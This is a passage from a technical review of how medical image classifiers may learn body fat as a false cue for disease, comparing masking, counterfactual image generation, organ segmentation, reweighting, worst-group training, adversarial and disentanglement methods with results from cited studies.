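The score of 0.47 for lungs alone does not prove that the networks did not use the lungs. They had not been trained on images with everything but the lungs blacked out, so their output may reflect how unfamiliar those images were. Networks trained on such images did well, so the images contained enough information for the task.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) measured this disturbance in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* by covering a randomly chosen eighth of each chest X-ray, avoiding the regions most associated with a shortcut. A vision transformer network lost 6.5 percentage points of accuracy, and a ResNet-50 network lost 1.5. If covering the fat lowered accuracy by 6 points, a developer would need to know the effect of covering an equal area elsewhere before attributing the drop to the fat.

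Jaheen's test of whether a classifier relies on the cancer takes the two obvious precautions of filling the masked area with plausible tissue and subtracting the effect of filling similar areas elsewhere. The second is difficult with fat because it forms a ring around the trunk, and no other part of the scan has that shape. A developer could compare strips of fat with strips of muscle, but would then mask only part of the cue.

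### Changing the thickness of the fat

Replacing the fat in a patient's image with a thicker or thinner layer avoids the blank area that masking leaves, and tests more precisely whether the network uses the amount of fat. If it does, its score should rise or fall with the thickness of the layer, even though the heart and lungs are unchanged.

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained ten classifiers for pleural effusion on data with increasingly strong links between the disease and the direction of the X-ray beam. They then used an image generator to redraw each X-ray as if the beam had passed through the patient the other way. This changed 11% of the effusion predictions when the training data had no built-in link and 47% when the link was strongest. AUROCs on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so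 this score gave little sign that the classifiers were relying on beam direction.

The 11% shows why the test needs a comparison classifier. Some predictions may change because the generator altered more than the direction of the beam. When the researchers evaluated the generator, a separate classifier found the original effusion status in only 73% of the redrawn images, although some mismatches may have been that classifier's mistakes.

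No published study appears to have made the same swap for subcutaneous fat. This would be harder because adding fat moves the whole body's outline, and Xing and colleagues note that editing inside a mask can't capture such global changes. The generator would need training images with fat measurements. A modest number might be enough, since an existing generator learned to change the beam direction in a new collection from 5% of that collection's images, but fat is a subtler attribute. If larger patients in the training images tended to have larger hearts, the generator might enlarge the heart whenever it thickened the fat. The developer would then also be testing the classifier's response to heart failure.

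*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses the classifier itself, rather than a separate generator, to work out what information would turn a "healthy" image into a "diseased" one. This avoids the generator's assumptions, but it is a different test because the classifier determines what changes. A developer who wants to know the effect of two extra centimetres of fat still has to change only the fat.

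### Searching for shortcut regions automatically

Achara and colleagues developed their method to find the regions a shortcut involves, including patterns that occur in only some of the images. The user has to name a suspect attribute and then train two more networks on data in which the attribute and the disease are unrelated. One network predicts the attribute and the other predicts the disease.

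The software makes a heat map from each of the three networks for every image, divides each map into a grid and ranks the cells by heat. It looks for cells where the suspect classifier's map matches the attribute network's map in ways that the fair disease network's map does not explain. It then sorts the images into groups with similar patterns.

In one chest X-ray study, researchers built a link between sex and pleural effusion into the training data that held for 90% of the images. The shortcut patterns lay around the breast shadows and in lower regions outside the lungs, while the disease patterns lay over the lungs. Because breasts are partly fat, the result is relevant to shortcuts in the body wall, but the attribute was sex and the study did not separate fat from other tissue.

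Covering the shortcut regions gave mixed evidence that the models relied on them. In the vision transformer, it narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups of patients by 7.3 percentage points, while covering random regions widened the gap by 23.2. In the ResNet-50, covering the shortcut regions narrowed the gap by 5.9 points, but covering random regions narrowed it by 5.7, so the location of the covered regions may not have mattered.

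To search for fat, a developer would need BMI or a fat measurement for thousands of training images, including enough lean patients with the disease and obese patients without it to break the link between fat and disease. Achara and colleagues acknowledge that the grid works best when images line up, and the body wall of a large patient falls in different cells from that of a small one. They also had less success suppressing shortcuts in tissue slides and skin photographs, where the cue was often colour or texture across the whole image, as graininess caused by a large body would be.

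An older method, Spectral Relevance Analysis, doesn't require anyone to name the suspected attribute in advance. It sorts heat maps into clusters, which a person then inspects, so it could reveal a group of patients whose heat maps are bright along the body wall. It would miss fat that the network detected from the centre of the chest, unless the person recognised the pattern.

In *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) look for the network layer where a shortcut appears, rather than the image region. They use prediction depth, which is roughly how early in the network an image's classification settles, and find that the depth at which a shortcut appears is related to the shortcut's visual complexity. This avoids having to locate a diffuse cue in the image. But knowing the layer does not identify the cue, so a developer would still have to change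 the fat and see whether the diagnosis changes.

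## Whether segmentation removes the shortcut

Segmentation removes the shortcut only if deleting the fat from a scan also deletes the information about how much fat there was, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. In this approach, a developer uses segmentation to find the heart and lungs and deletes everything else, so the network's input excludes the layer of subcutaneous fat. The aim is to stop the classifier from relying on a link between obesity and heart failure in the training data. The approach is appealing because it needs no BMI records or extra patients.

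### Deleting everything except the organ

Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, give a typical recipe for chest X-rays:

1. Train a segmentation network on X-rays in which the lungs are already outlined.
2. Use it to mark every pixel of a new X-ray as lung or not lung.
3. Remove stray specks from this mask and widen it by a few pixels.
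4. Blank out everything outside the mask, crop the picture to the lungs and resize it to a standard 300 by 300 pixels.
5. Train the classifier on the resulting pictures.

Resizing hides how large the lungs were. Hiding an organ's size would be a mistake when the disease enlarges that organ, as heart failure enlarges the heart. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025), which studies networks that outline the heart on MRI, instead crops every image to a box big enough for the largest heart in the training set. This keeps the heart's size visible, but a small heart leaves room in the box for other tissue, possibly including fat.

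The researchers placed the box in two ways. The first method used correct outlines of the heart, which show the best that cropping could achieve but aren't available for a new patient. The second method can be used in practice. One network finds the heart in the full image, and another works on the crop. The full image includes all the fat, so the network that finds the heart can still make mistakes that depend on body size.

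### Penalising attention outside the organ

A developer can also leave the image whole and change the loss function to penalize the network for using the wrong region. Draelos and Carin (2021), in *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes*, did this with AxialNet, a network trained to identify 80 abnormalities in chest CT scans. Their software uses the radiologist's report to determine which organ contains each abnormality, and a second program marks the lungs and the central chest on the scan. The two outputs are combined to define an allowed region for each abnormality.

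During training, AxialNet produces a heat map for each abnormality with a method called HiResCAM. Grad-CAM averages the effects of a feature map over the whole grid, but HiResCAM keeps them separate for each cell. Draelos and Carin prove that, for AxialNet, the resulting map shows which cells of the last convolutional layer raised the score. They then add a penalty, the mask loss:

mask loss = −Σ log(1 − a), summed over cells outside the allowed region

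total loss = classification loss + ⅓ × mask loss

Here a is the heat at a cell. A forbidden cell with a heat of 0.1 adds about 0.11 to the mask loss, and one with a heat of 0.9 adds about 2.3. Cells inside the organ add nothing, so the mask loss doesn't penalize the network for using only a small part of the organ.

Draelos and Carin trained AxialNet with and without the mask loss, using a dataset of 36,316 scans. The mask loss raised the average share of the highlighted area that fell within the correct organ from 20.7% to 27.6%. This is a relative improvement of 33%, as they report, but nearly three quarters of the highlighted area was still outside the organ.

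The most relevant example is atherosclerosis (a build-up of deposits in the artery walls) in the large vessels near the heart. Without the mask loss, AxialNet gave an overweight patient with the disease a probability 170% above its average, and the heat map highlighted fat in the body wall instead of the vessel. A thinner patient with obvious deposits scored only 108% above average. With the mask loss, the thinner patient's score rose to 157% above average, and the highlighted area moved towards the vessel.

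This comes closer than the lymphedema study to showing that a classifier learned to use fat as a false cue from ordinary hospital data, because the fat here isn't the diseased tissue. But the evidence is heat maps from two patients, and nobody altered the fat to test whether the classifier's score changed. Draelos and Carin say only that the network may have exploited the correlation.

The network could also satisfy the mask loss while still relying on fat, by moving information about the surrounding fat into the allowed cells over the vessel.

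Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, replace the fixed penalty with a second network, called a discriminator. It receives either a real lung mask or one of the classifier's heat maps and learns to tell them apart. The classifier then gets a lower loss when the discriminator mistakes its heat map for a mask:

total loss = classification loss − 0.5 × log D

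D is the probability the discriminator assigns to the heat map being a real mask. The developer trains the two networks in alternation and discards the discriminator afterward, so the hospital needs no masks.

One study tested segmentation on X-rays of COVID-19, other lung infections and healthy lungs. With segmentation, the share of a DenseNet-121's heatmap intensity that fell outside the lungs dropped from 32.5% to 27.0%. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, rose from 0.898 to 0.926. All the images came from one public collection, and the researchers added altered copies of X-rays in the smaller classes before splitting the data into training and test sets. If copies of the same X-ray ended up in both sets, both F1 scores are too high.

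The discriminator doesn't receive the X-ray as input, so it rewards heat in the general shape of lungs, regardless of where the evidence is in that patient's image. Batchuluun and colleagues found that some misclassified images had heat on too small a part of the lung. Even a heat map that fit the lungs perfectly would still include the fat that overlaps them on an X-ray.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, found that training with expert masks can improve performance on data that differ from the training set. But the networks whose saliency maps shifted furthest towards the marked region were not reliably the ones that improved, so it isn't clear that the shift causes the improvement. The researchers suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image. Body size is a plausible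 example, since it affects the whole scan.

### Measuring the tissues first

The strictest approach gives the classifier measurements instead of an image. Software segments the scan and measures features such as the volume of the liver or the brightness of the muscle. The developer then chooses which measurements to use and trains a simple model on them. The diabetes study by Remedios and colleagues worked this way, although it deliberately included measurements of fat.

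Rubio-García, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *FocusedON-BC*, describe a program that could measure muscle and fat on abdominal CT. One network separates the body from the background, and a second uses five neighbouring slices to outline the muscle, visceral fat and subcutaneous fat. The program then counts any pixel below −30 Hounsfield units within the muscle outline as fat inside the muscle. The researchers tested only the measurements and did not train a classifier on them.

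When a classifier uses a list of measurements from a segmented scan, anyone can check whether subcutaneous fat is on the list, which is impossible with the internal features of a neural network. However, the classifier can't use any sign of disease that nobody thought to measure. Leaving fat off the list also doesn't make the other measurements independent of it. Heavier people tend to have more muscle and larger organs, so a model given only muscle area and liver volume could still roughly estimate a patient's weight.

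### Body size without the fat

Masked images can still contain signs of a patient's body size. The size of the organ can remain visible, abdominal fat can push up the diaphragm and change the shape of the lungs, and the extra noise in a large patient's scan remains in the pixels the mask keeps.

Langner, Strand and colleagues (2020), in *Large-scale biometry with interpretable neural network regression on UK Biobank body MRI*, trained networks to estimate 64 body measurements from neck-to-knee scans of up to 31,172 British volunteers. The networks estimated weight with an average error of 0.8 kg and the volume of subcutaneous abdominal fat to within about 220 millilitres. When the researchers averaged the heat maps of about 3,000 people, the network for BMI appeared to rely mostly on the knees and lungs, not on the thick fat around the abdomen.

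This is a reason not to assume that a network will judge body size from the fat itself. However, the researchers flattened each scan into a front view and a side view, so the lung region also contained the fat in front of, behind and beside the lungs. They also didn't test a network given only the knees or lungs. The networks' estimates of grip strength better illustrate how information survives. Their average error for the right hand was about 5 kg, although the arms were usually outside the image.

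The only direct evidence on cropping and body fat comes from networks that outline the heart in MRI scans, not ones that diagnose disease. These networks performed unequally for Black and white people. *An investigation into the causes of race bias in AI-based cine CMR* concludes that differences in body fat outside the heart are a likely cause. Cropping the images to the heart reduced the inequality but did not eliminate it, so either the cropped images still contained information about body composition or something else contributed.

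Teixeira and colleagues tested whether masking everything outside the lungs hid which collection an X-ray came from. They trained networks to identify the collection from full and masked images. The F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.78 with masking, but for one of the main collections it was still 0.91. Their lung masks were very accurate, so better segmentation would probably not have solved the problem. Part of the remaining signal may have been the disease itself, because most of the COVID-19 images came from one collection and most of the healthy ones from another.

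A developer could adapt this test to fat by training a network to predict BMI from the masked images, separately in patients with and without the disease. If the AUROC stayed near the 0.91 that Jabbour and colleagues reported for recognising obesity on full X-rays, the mask would have removed very little of the information about BMI. No one appears to have published this test.

### Comparing classifiers with and without masks

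Masking usually lowers a classifier's scores on patients from the same source as its training data. In the COVID-19 study, the best F1 score for COVID-19 fell from 0.94 with full X-rays to 0.83 with masked ones, while the best score for other lung infections fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. *Enhancing the Generalizability of Deep Learning–Based Models for Lung Field Segmentation* cites a pneumonia classifier whose accuracy was 97.4% on full X-rays and 95.4% on masked ones.

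A lower score could mean that segmentation removed a shortcut, because a classifier that loses a shortcut should do worse on data where the shortcut works. Teixeira and colleagues favour this explanation. The heat maps of their full-image networks were often bright in the upper corners, where many X-rays carry printed labels, including one for portable machines. But the score would also fall if the mask had removed real evidence.

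To tell the two apart, researchers have to test both classifiers on patients from elsewhere, where a false cue should fail. Teixeira and colleagues ran this kind of test, but only on masked images. They trained networks on COVID-19 images from one collection and tested them on COVID-19 images from others, with an average F1 score of 0.74 and an AUROC of 0.90. The experiment can't show whether full images would have done worse.

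The width of the mask also matters. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification*, Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) compared full X-rays with tightly and loosely masked ones, using 10,486 images from a large American collection. They widened the lung masks by 15 pixels for the tight version and 50 for the loose one, then trained networks to recognise five abnormalities, including pneumonia and fluid in the lungs.

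Tight masks consistently made the networks worse at recognising the abnormalities. A ResNet-50 trained on full images did best overall, but networks trained with loose masks came close and were better at identifying normal X-rays. The researchers think the wider margin preserved useful context near the lungs, such as the outline of the heart. A margin wide enough to include that context will also include some of the chest wall, which is a problem for developers trying to exclude fat.

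### When the mask becomes the cue

Masking can also give a network a cue that was hard to use before. The clearest example is skull-stripping, a routine step in brain research that removes everything outside the brain, including the skull and scalp, from an MRI scan. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) studied its effect with 990 scans of people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 of people without it, matched for age and sex.

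A network trained on whole heads was 71% accurate on average, and one trained on stripped brains was 82% accurate, so masking seemed to help. The researchers then converted the scans to pure black and white at three brightness thresholds, which removed the contrast between grey and white matter, and trained new networks on them.

| Version of the scan | AUROC, whole head | AUROC, skull-stripped |
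|---|---|---|
| Original greys | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Black and white, low threshold | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Black and white, high threshold | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The networks classified the stripped scans almost as well after the images were converted to black and white, even at the low threshold, which left little except the silhouette of the brain. The heat maps were brightest along the brain's edge. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that stripping had created a sharp outline around the brain, and that the networks were using the brain's shape and volume.

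Whether this is a shortcut is debatable. Brain volume is real evidence of Alzheimer's disease, which shrinks the brain, though many other conditions do too. The outline also can't fully explain the results, because images of whole heads scored 0.78 at the high threshold, which made inner structures such as the fluid-filled ventricles stand out. Still, the study shows that a higher score after masking doesn't prove that the network is now using better evidence inside the organ.

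The outline of a mask that follows the inner edge of the subcutaneous fat on an abdominal CT would show how wide the trunk is. A network could use that width as the glaucoma networks in *Mask of truth* used the size of their masks. Cropping every patient's scan to the same rectangle hides the outline but lets some of the surrounding tissue back in.

### Errors in the segmentation

All these methods depend on a segmenter, which is usually a neural network trained on examples and can learn shortcuts of its own. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) demonstrated two in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*. The first was in pregnancy ultrasound images, on which staff had typed labels and placed measurement markers. Digitally erasing the labels and markers lowered the Dice score for the fetal head from 0.77 to 0.71. The Dice score measures accuracy as twice the area shared by the correct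 and predicted outlines, divided by the sum of their two areas, so a perfect match scores 1.

The second was in photographs of skin, where the lesion is usually near the centre. Many networks surround an image with zeros while processing it, which lets them detect where the edge is. The segmenter had learned that pixels near the edge are background, so it missed lesions there. Training on randomly cropped photographs fixed this. A large patient's body wall lies nearer the edge of a CT image than a slim patient's, so a segmenter trained mostly on slim patients might leave some of the outer fat unmasked in large patients. Lin and colleagues did not test this.

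Rubio-García and colleagues did compare accuracy across body sizes, and their program had the most trouble with thin patients:

| BMI group | Patients | Dice, visceral fat | Dice, subcutaneous fat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underweight (under 18.5) | 21 | 0.921 | 0.966 |
| Normal (18.5 to 25) | 101 | 0.939 | 0.981 |
| Overweight (25 to 30) | 88 | 0.964 | 0.987 |
| Obese (over 30) | 44 | 0.974 | 0.989 |

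The scores are high, and the gap for subcutaneous fat is small. Part of this gap arises because a one-pixel error along the boundary is a larger share of a thin layer than of a thick one. In a separate test, one underweight patient had only 7.4 square centimetres of visceral fat on the slice, so an error of 4.1 square centimetres was a 56% error. The table also omits about half of the 518 patients because their BMI was unknown.

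Even small segmentation errors can matter if they follow a pattern. If a program regularly leaves slivers of fat at the edge of the mask in thin patients but not in obese ones, the classifier can use the slivers to identify thin patients. Disease can cause segmentation errors too. In the AxialNet study, the program failed to find one or both lungs in 4% of scans. The researchers attributed the missing lungs to severe disease and replaced those masks with simple blocks. If a developer fed such masks directly to a classifier, a block would be a sign that the patient was very ill.

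### When the evidence is in the fat or beside the organ

For some diseases, masking out subcutaneous fat would remove evidence needed for the diagnosis. A network for lymphedema needs the subcutaneous tissue, and the fat ratio for Crohn's disease is calculated from both visceral and subcutaneous fat. A tight lung mask can also cut off a pleural effusion. Before masking anything, a developer therefore has to ask a doctor where each disease can appear. AxialNet's mask loss allows for these differences by giving each abnormality its own region.

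A mask cannot separate good evidence from a false cue when both are in the same place, as swelling and ordinary fat are in lymphedema. Measuring the tissues first might work better. A developer could give the classifier the brightness of the fat and the difference in thickness between the two legs, but leave out the total amount of fat. This would help when one leg is swollen, but the difference in thickness would be much less useful when both are.

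## Whether changing the training removes the shortcut

A developer can leave the image unaltered and change the training so that using fat no longer helps the classifier. This can greatly weaken a shortcut, but most methods need a fat measurement for every training patient, and none reliably removes the shortcut completely. The frozen network that Jabbour and colleagues tried appears to be the only such method tested on body fat. The rest of the evidence comes from other shortcuts, mainly sex, age and medical devices.

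### Giving the exceptions more weight

In the first invented hospital, responding to fat pays because 800 of the 1,000 patients are either obese and diseased or lean and healthy. Reweighting removes that advantage by multiplying each patient's loss by a weight:

weight = all patients ÷ (number of groups × patients in this group)

| Group | Patients | Weight | Patients × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
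| Obese, diseased | 400 | 0.625 | 250 |
| Obese, healthy | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Lean, diseased | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Lean, healthy | 400 | 0.625 | 250 |

Each group now counts as 250 patients, so the disease is equally common among obese and lean patients. The rule that uses only fat classifies 80% of the original patients correctly, but only 50% of the weighted ones. Resampling, which means showing images from the small groups to the network more often instead of changing the weights, has much the same effect.

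Making the groups equal also sets the overall disease rate to 50%. This does no harm here because half the patients already have the disease, but it would inflate the predicted probabilities for a rare disease. To keep the original rate, a developer can weight each group by the share of patients it would have if fat and disease were unrelated, divided by its actual share. For obese patients with the disease, the weight is again 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 0.625.

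Neither method adds information. Half the total weight now rests on 200 patients, and by a standard formula for effective sample size, the weighted data are equivalent to about 640 equally weighted patients. A large network may also memorise those 200 images, after which training on them no longer moves it towards better evidence. Reweighting cannot help if a group is empty, so it could not have helped the network that Jabbour and colleagues trained on a fully skewed set of patients.

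### Training for the worst-off group

Worst-group training, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss over all patients with the average loss in whichever group is doing worst:

loss = max(L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄)

The effect is easier to see in error rates than in losses. The rule that uses only fat is wrong on 20% of all patients, but on 100% of the lean diseased ones. The hypothetical classifier that ignores fat is wrong on 20% of every group, which gives it the same overall error rate. But its worst-group error rate is 20% rather than 100%, so training that minimises worst-group error strongly favours it.

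A classifier can also do badly on a group for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. If scans of very large patients are hard to read, worst-group training may give the most weight to images that don't contain enough information for a diagnosis.

### Removing the attribute from the features

Adversarial training uses the same device as ShorT, a second output that predicts the unwanted attribute, with its training signal reversed so that the shared layers encode the attribute more weakly. For fat, the loss for those layers would be:

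loss = disease loss − λ × fat loss

The number λ sets how strongly the training pushes fat out of the features.

Adversarial training is not guaranteed to remove the attribute. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), which appears to use gene data, reports that stronger adversarial training made the confounders harder to recover from a network's features, but that a newly trained classifier could still partly recover them.

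Feature disentanglement gives the attribute a place of its own instead. The network divides its features into one part for the disease and another for the confounder, and the loss penalises any statistical dependence between them:

loss = average of the disease and confounder losses + λ × dependence

Distance correlation is one measure of dependence. The software calculates how far apart each pair of images is in the disease features and in the confounder features, then checks whether the two sets of distances rise and fall together. The measure is zero only when the two sets of features are independent.

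Müller and Berens compared these methods on three image datasets. In handwritten digits, the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the shortcut was the thickness of the pen stroke. In chest X-rays, the task was to recognise pleural effusion, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. In cross-sectional scans of the retina, the task was to recognise drusen (small deposits), and the shortcut was an artificial filter that imitated scanner noise. The link between shortcut and label held for 95% of the training images.

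The table gives AUROCs on test images in which the researchers reversed the link. The last column shows how often a simple classifier correctly identified a patient's sex from the features meant for detecting effusion. Chance is 50%.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans | Sex recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing by resampling | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
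| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |

Rebalancing combined with distance correlation gave the most consistent results. Minimising mutual information, another measure of dependence, worked nearly as well without rebalancing, but training on the chest X-rays took 52 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for rebalancing with distance correlation.

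Distance correlation alone helped little on the chest X-rays, probably because sex and effusion went together in 95% of the training images. Even perfect features for the two would have been strongly dependent, so the penalty conflicted with learning the diagnosis. Rebalancing first breaks the link in the data, so the two parts of the loss no longer conflict.

Of the three shortcuts, only sex occurs naturally in the images. For sex, rebalancing alone did about as well as the winning combination (0.84 and 0.85, each uncertain by several points). The combination hid sex better, but a model can encode sex without using it to classify images. For a developer with BMI records, these results suggest starting with rebalancing and adding disentanglement only if tests still show reliance on fat.

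The benefits also depended on how strong the link was. The methods helped little with the digits until the link exceeded 85%, but several already helped with sex on chest X-rays at 70% to 85%. Müller and Berens also compressed each image into four numbers, two for each part, and a network with hundreds of features may be harder to separate as cleanly.

### When nobody has recorded the patients' fat

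Hospitals often have no BMI on file for a scan. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports patients' age and sex for six large public collections of chest X-rays, and race for two of them, but doesn't report BMI for any. A developer can't form the four groups without some estimate of who is obese.

One way to avoid this problem is Just Train Twice, which trains a network, finds the training images it misclassified, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. In the invented hospital, a first network that used only fat would misclassify exactly the 200 exceptions. With real data, the misclassified images also include scans that are mislabeled or unreadable, and these would gain weight too.

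In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the missing labels from a few examples. An expert marks 20 images with the suspected cue and 20 without it, with half of each set from patients with the disease. A network already trained on medical images turns each image into a list of numbers, and the software averages the lists for each set. It then labels every other image according to which average its list is closer to. The estimated labels had an AUROC of 0.97 for medical devices on chest X-rays and 0.81 for rulers in skin photographs.

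SpurCon then trains a small add-on network with a contrastive loss, which pulls images with the same diagnosis together and pushes images with different diagnoses apart. For each image, the loss is:

loss = −(4 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + 1 × S₃)

Each S is an average similarity score, on a logarithmic scale, between the image and others with the same diagnosis. S₁ covers images of the same patient that differ in the shortcut, S₂ images of the same patient that share it, and S₃ images of other patients. The largest weight therefore goes to making the classifier represent a patient's images similarly with and without the shortcut.

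The chest X-ray test concerned pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A classifier can learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapse. In the training data, about 98% of the images in each class matched the link between devices and disease. Accuracy in the worst group was 35.6% with ordinary training, 71.0% with simple reweighting and 73.0% with SpurCon. Reweighting with the estimated labels therefore accounted for nearly all of SpurCon's improvement over ordinary training. Just Train Twice reached 57.3% with a different underlying network, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

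In the skin photographs, the ordinary classifier was 98.2% accurate overall but wrong about every image in its worst group. Reweighting raised worst-group accuracy to 58.6% but lowered overall accuracy to 74.8%. SpurCon raised worst-group accuracy to 65.0% and lowered overall accuracy to 80.3%. The test set contained only 115 malignant images, 27 of them with rulers, so a few images could change which method ranked higher. SpurCon's advantage was clearer on bird photographs, where the shortcut was the background. Its worst-group accuracy there was 87.1%, compared with 79.4% for reweighting.

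A developer could try the labelling step on fat by marking 20 X-rays of obese patients and 20 of lean ones. The contrastive step would be harder to transfer, because few patients have scans from both an obese and a lean period with the same diagnosis each time. A chest tube can go in one day and come out the next, so a hospital may have pairs of X-rays showing the same patient with and without it. Such pairs seem to matter, because giving them extra weight in a test on artificial images raised worst-group accuracy from 58.1% to 80.7%.

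Poor labels would also lower accuracy. When Nadir and colleagues deliberately corrupted 20% of the estimated ruler labels, SpurCon's worst-group accuracy fell to 54.7%, lower than reweighting achieved with the uncorrupted labels.

### Fat is a quantity, not a group

Unlike a chest tube, which is either present or absent, fat varies continuously. Balancing two broad fat groups therefore has the same weakness as testing in wide strata, because fat still varies within each group. Of the attributes tested, age is the most similar to fat, since it is also continuous, visible on an X-ray and partly a real risk factor.

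Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, avoid age bands by penalising a slope. After one pass through the training data, they measured the network's error on each image as the gap between the predicted probability and the true label. Among patients with the disease, errors fell with age. Among patients without it, errors rose. The network was evidently leaning towards "diseased" for older people. The new loss flattens both lines:

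loss = classification loss + 1.2 × (c₁ × slope₁² + c₀ × slope₀²)

The subscripts 1 and 0 stand for patients with and without the disease. The factor c, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the penalty when a batch of training images covers a narrow range of ages. The method also gives less weight to images far from the general trend, since their errors may have other causes.

The researchers tested the method on enlarged hearts in one X-ray collection, first with similar ages in training and testing, then with mostly younger patients in training and older ones in testing. The table shows how much the true and false positive rates changed per decade of age, so lower values are better.

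| Method | Similar ages | Strong age shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.2% | 32.3% |
| Resampling to even out ages | 30.9% | 38.0% |
| Adversarial | 21.7% | 32.2% |
| Worst-group, 10-year bands | 21.3% | 35.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| Slope penalty | 17.7% | 23.5% |

Adversarial and worst-group training helped when the ages matched, but lost all their advantage under the strong shift. The slope penalty kept much of its advantage and lowered AUROC by only about 0.003. On pleural effusion in another collection, the older methods did better than they had here, but the slope penalty still did best. Resampling's poor result is weak evidence about the reweighting rule above, because this version evened out the ages without making the disease equally common at each age.

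A developer would adapt the slope penalty by replacing age with BMI or the area of subcutaneous fat. Like the curves that Brown and colleagues fitted to error rates, the penalty would mainly detect steady trends. It would also penalize a classifier that correctly treated obesity as a risk factor.

### Forgetting a real cause

Suppose that fat helps cause the disease in the first invented hospital, and that a perfect classifier scores every diseased patient 1 and every healthy patient 0. Its average score is 0.8 for obese patients and 0.2 for lean ones, so a method that requires scores to be unrelated to fat would reject it, although it makes no errors. The developer could instead compare obese and lean patients only within the same diagnosis. The perfect classifier would pass that test, but the method could still remove real differences in disease severity.

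Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, analyse the problem for any confounder. Applied to fat, their model is:

expected outcome = baseline + effect of the image + effect of fat

A network given only the image provably learns the image's effect plus the best estimate of fat's effect that can be made from the image. The second part is the shortcut. Making the predictions uncorrelated with fat generally leaves some of the shortcut's bias in place. It also removes any part of the image's effect that fat itself produced, such as the enlargement of the heart in someone whose obesity led to heart failure.

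Their alternative is to train the image layers, then refit the last layer with the confounder as a separate input, so that the network doesn't have to infer the confounder's effect from the image. To make a prediction, they average over the values the confounder takes among the patients. If the confounder is fat, a doctor could then add the patient's BMI to the image evidence with less risk of counting fat twice.

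Pfeuffer and colleagues tested this by predicting heavy drinking from brain MRI scans of 14,617 British volunteers, after deliberately creating a link between drinking and age. The link lowered the ordinary network's AUROC on balanced test data from about 0.70 to 0.62. Including age recovered most of the loss, but only when the researchers trained the image layers on one group of people and refitted the last layer on another.

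The method would face two difficulties with fat. First, BMI measures it imprecisely, and the researchers show that measurement error leaves some bias no matter how many patients the developer adds. Second, in their simulations, the method needed more data when the confounder was easier to read from the image, and it failed when the confounder could be read perfectly. Fat is fairly easy to read from a chest X-ray, so separating its effect from the heart's could require a large collection of images.

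Reweighting trains the network as though obesity made the disease no more likely, so an obese patient with an ambiguous scan would get too low a probability in any hospital where obesity does raise the risk. Yang and colleagues recommend matching a model's reliance on such an attribute to the attribute's true causal effect instead of removing that reliance entirely, but few developers will know the effect precisely.

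### After the move to another hospital

Even a successful correction may not last. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The models covered four diagnostic labels, six training methods, and patient groups defined by age, sex, race, or sex and race combined. With ordinary training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Worst-group and adversarial training could close that gap with little change in AUROC.

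The researchers then tested the models on five other collections. For pleural effusion and age, the models with the smallest gaps in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.98. For collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, and only weakly positive in another 3.

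In Yang and colleagues' study, adversarial training gave the smallest gaps at other hospitals on average, which seems to conflict with Kurian and colleagues' results. But the studies tested different things, as Yang and colleagues averaged over several attributes and hospitals, while Kurian and colleagues' age study deliberately made one shift extreme. Trafton also describes the advantage as modest in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. In the same article, Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers, advises hospitals to test any outside model on their own patients. To test for the fat shortcut, a hospital would need its own BMI or fat measurements, even if the developer had already balanced the training data.

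### Blocking one cue can expose another

Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes networks that predicted from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. A knee contains no plausible sign of either. The networks were surprisingly accurate because they used cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and clinic markers. The researchers tried to remove these cues but had only marginal success. Brandon Hill, a co-author of the study, says that a network prevented from learning one cue would learn another it had ignored.

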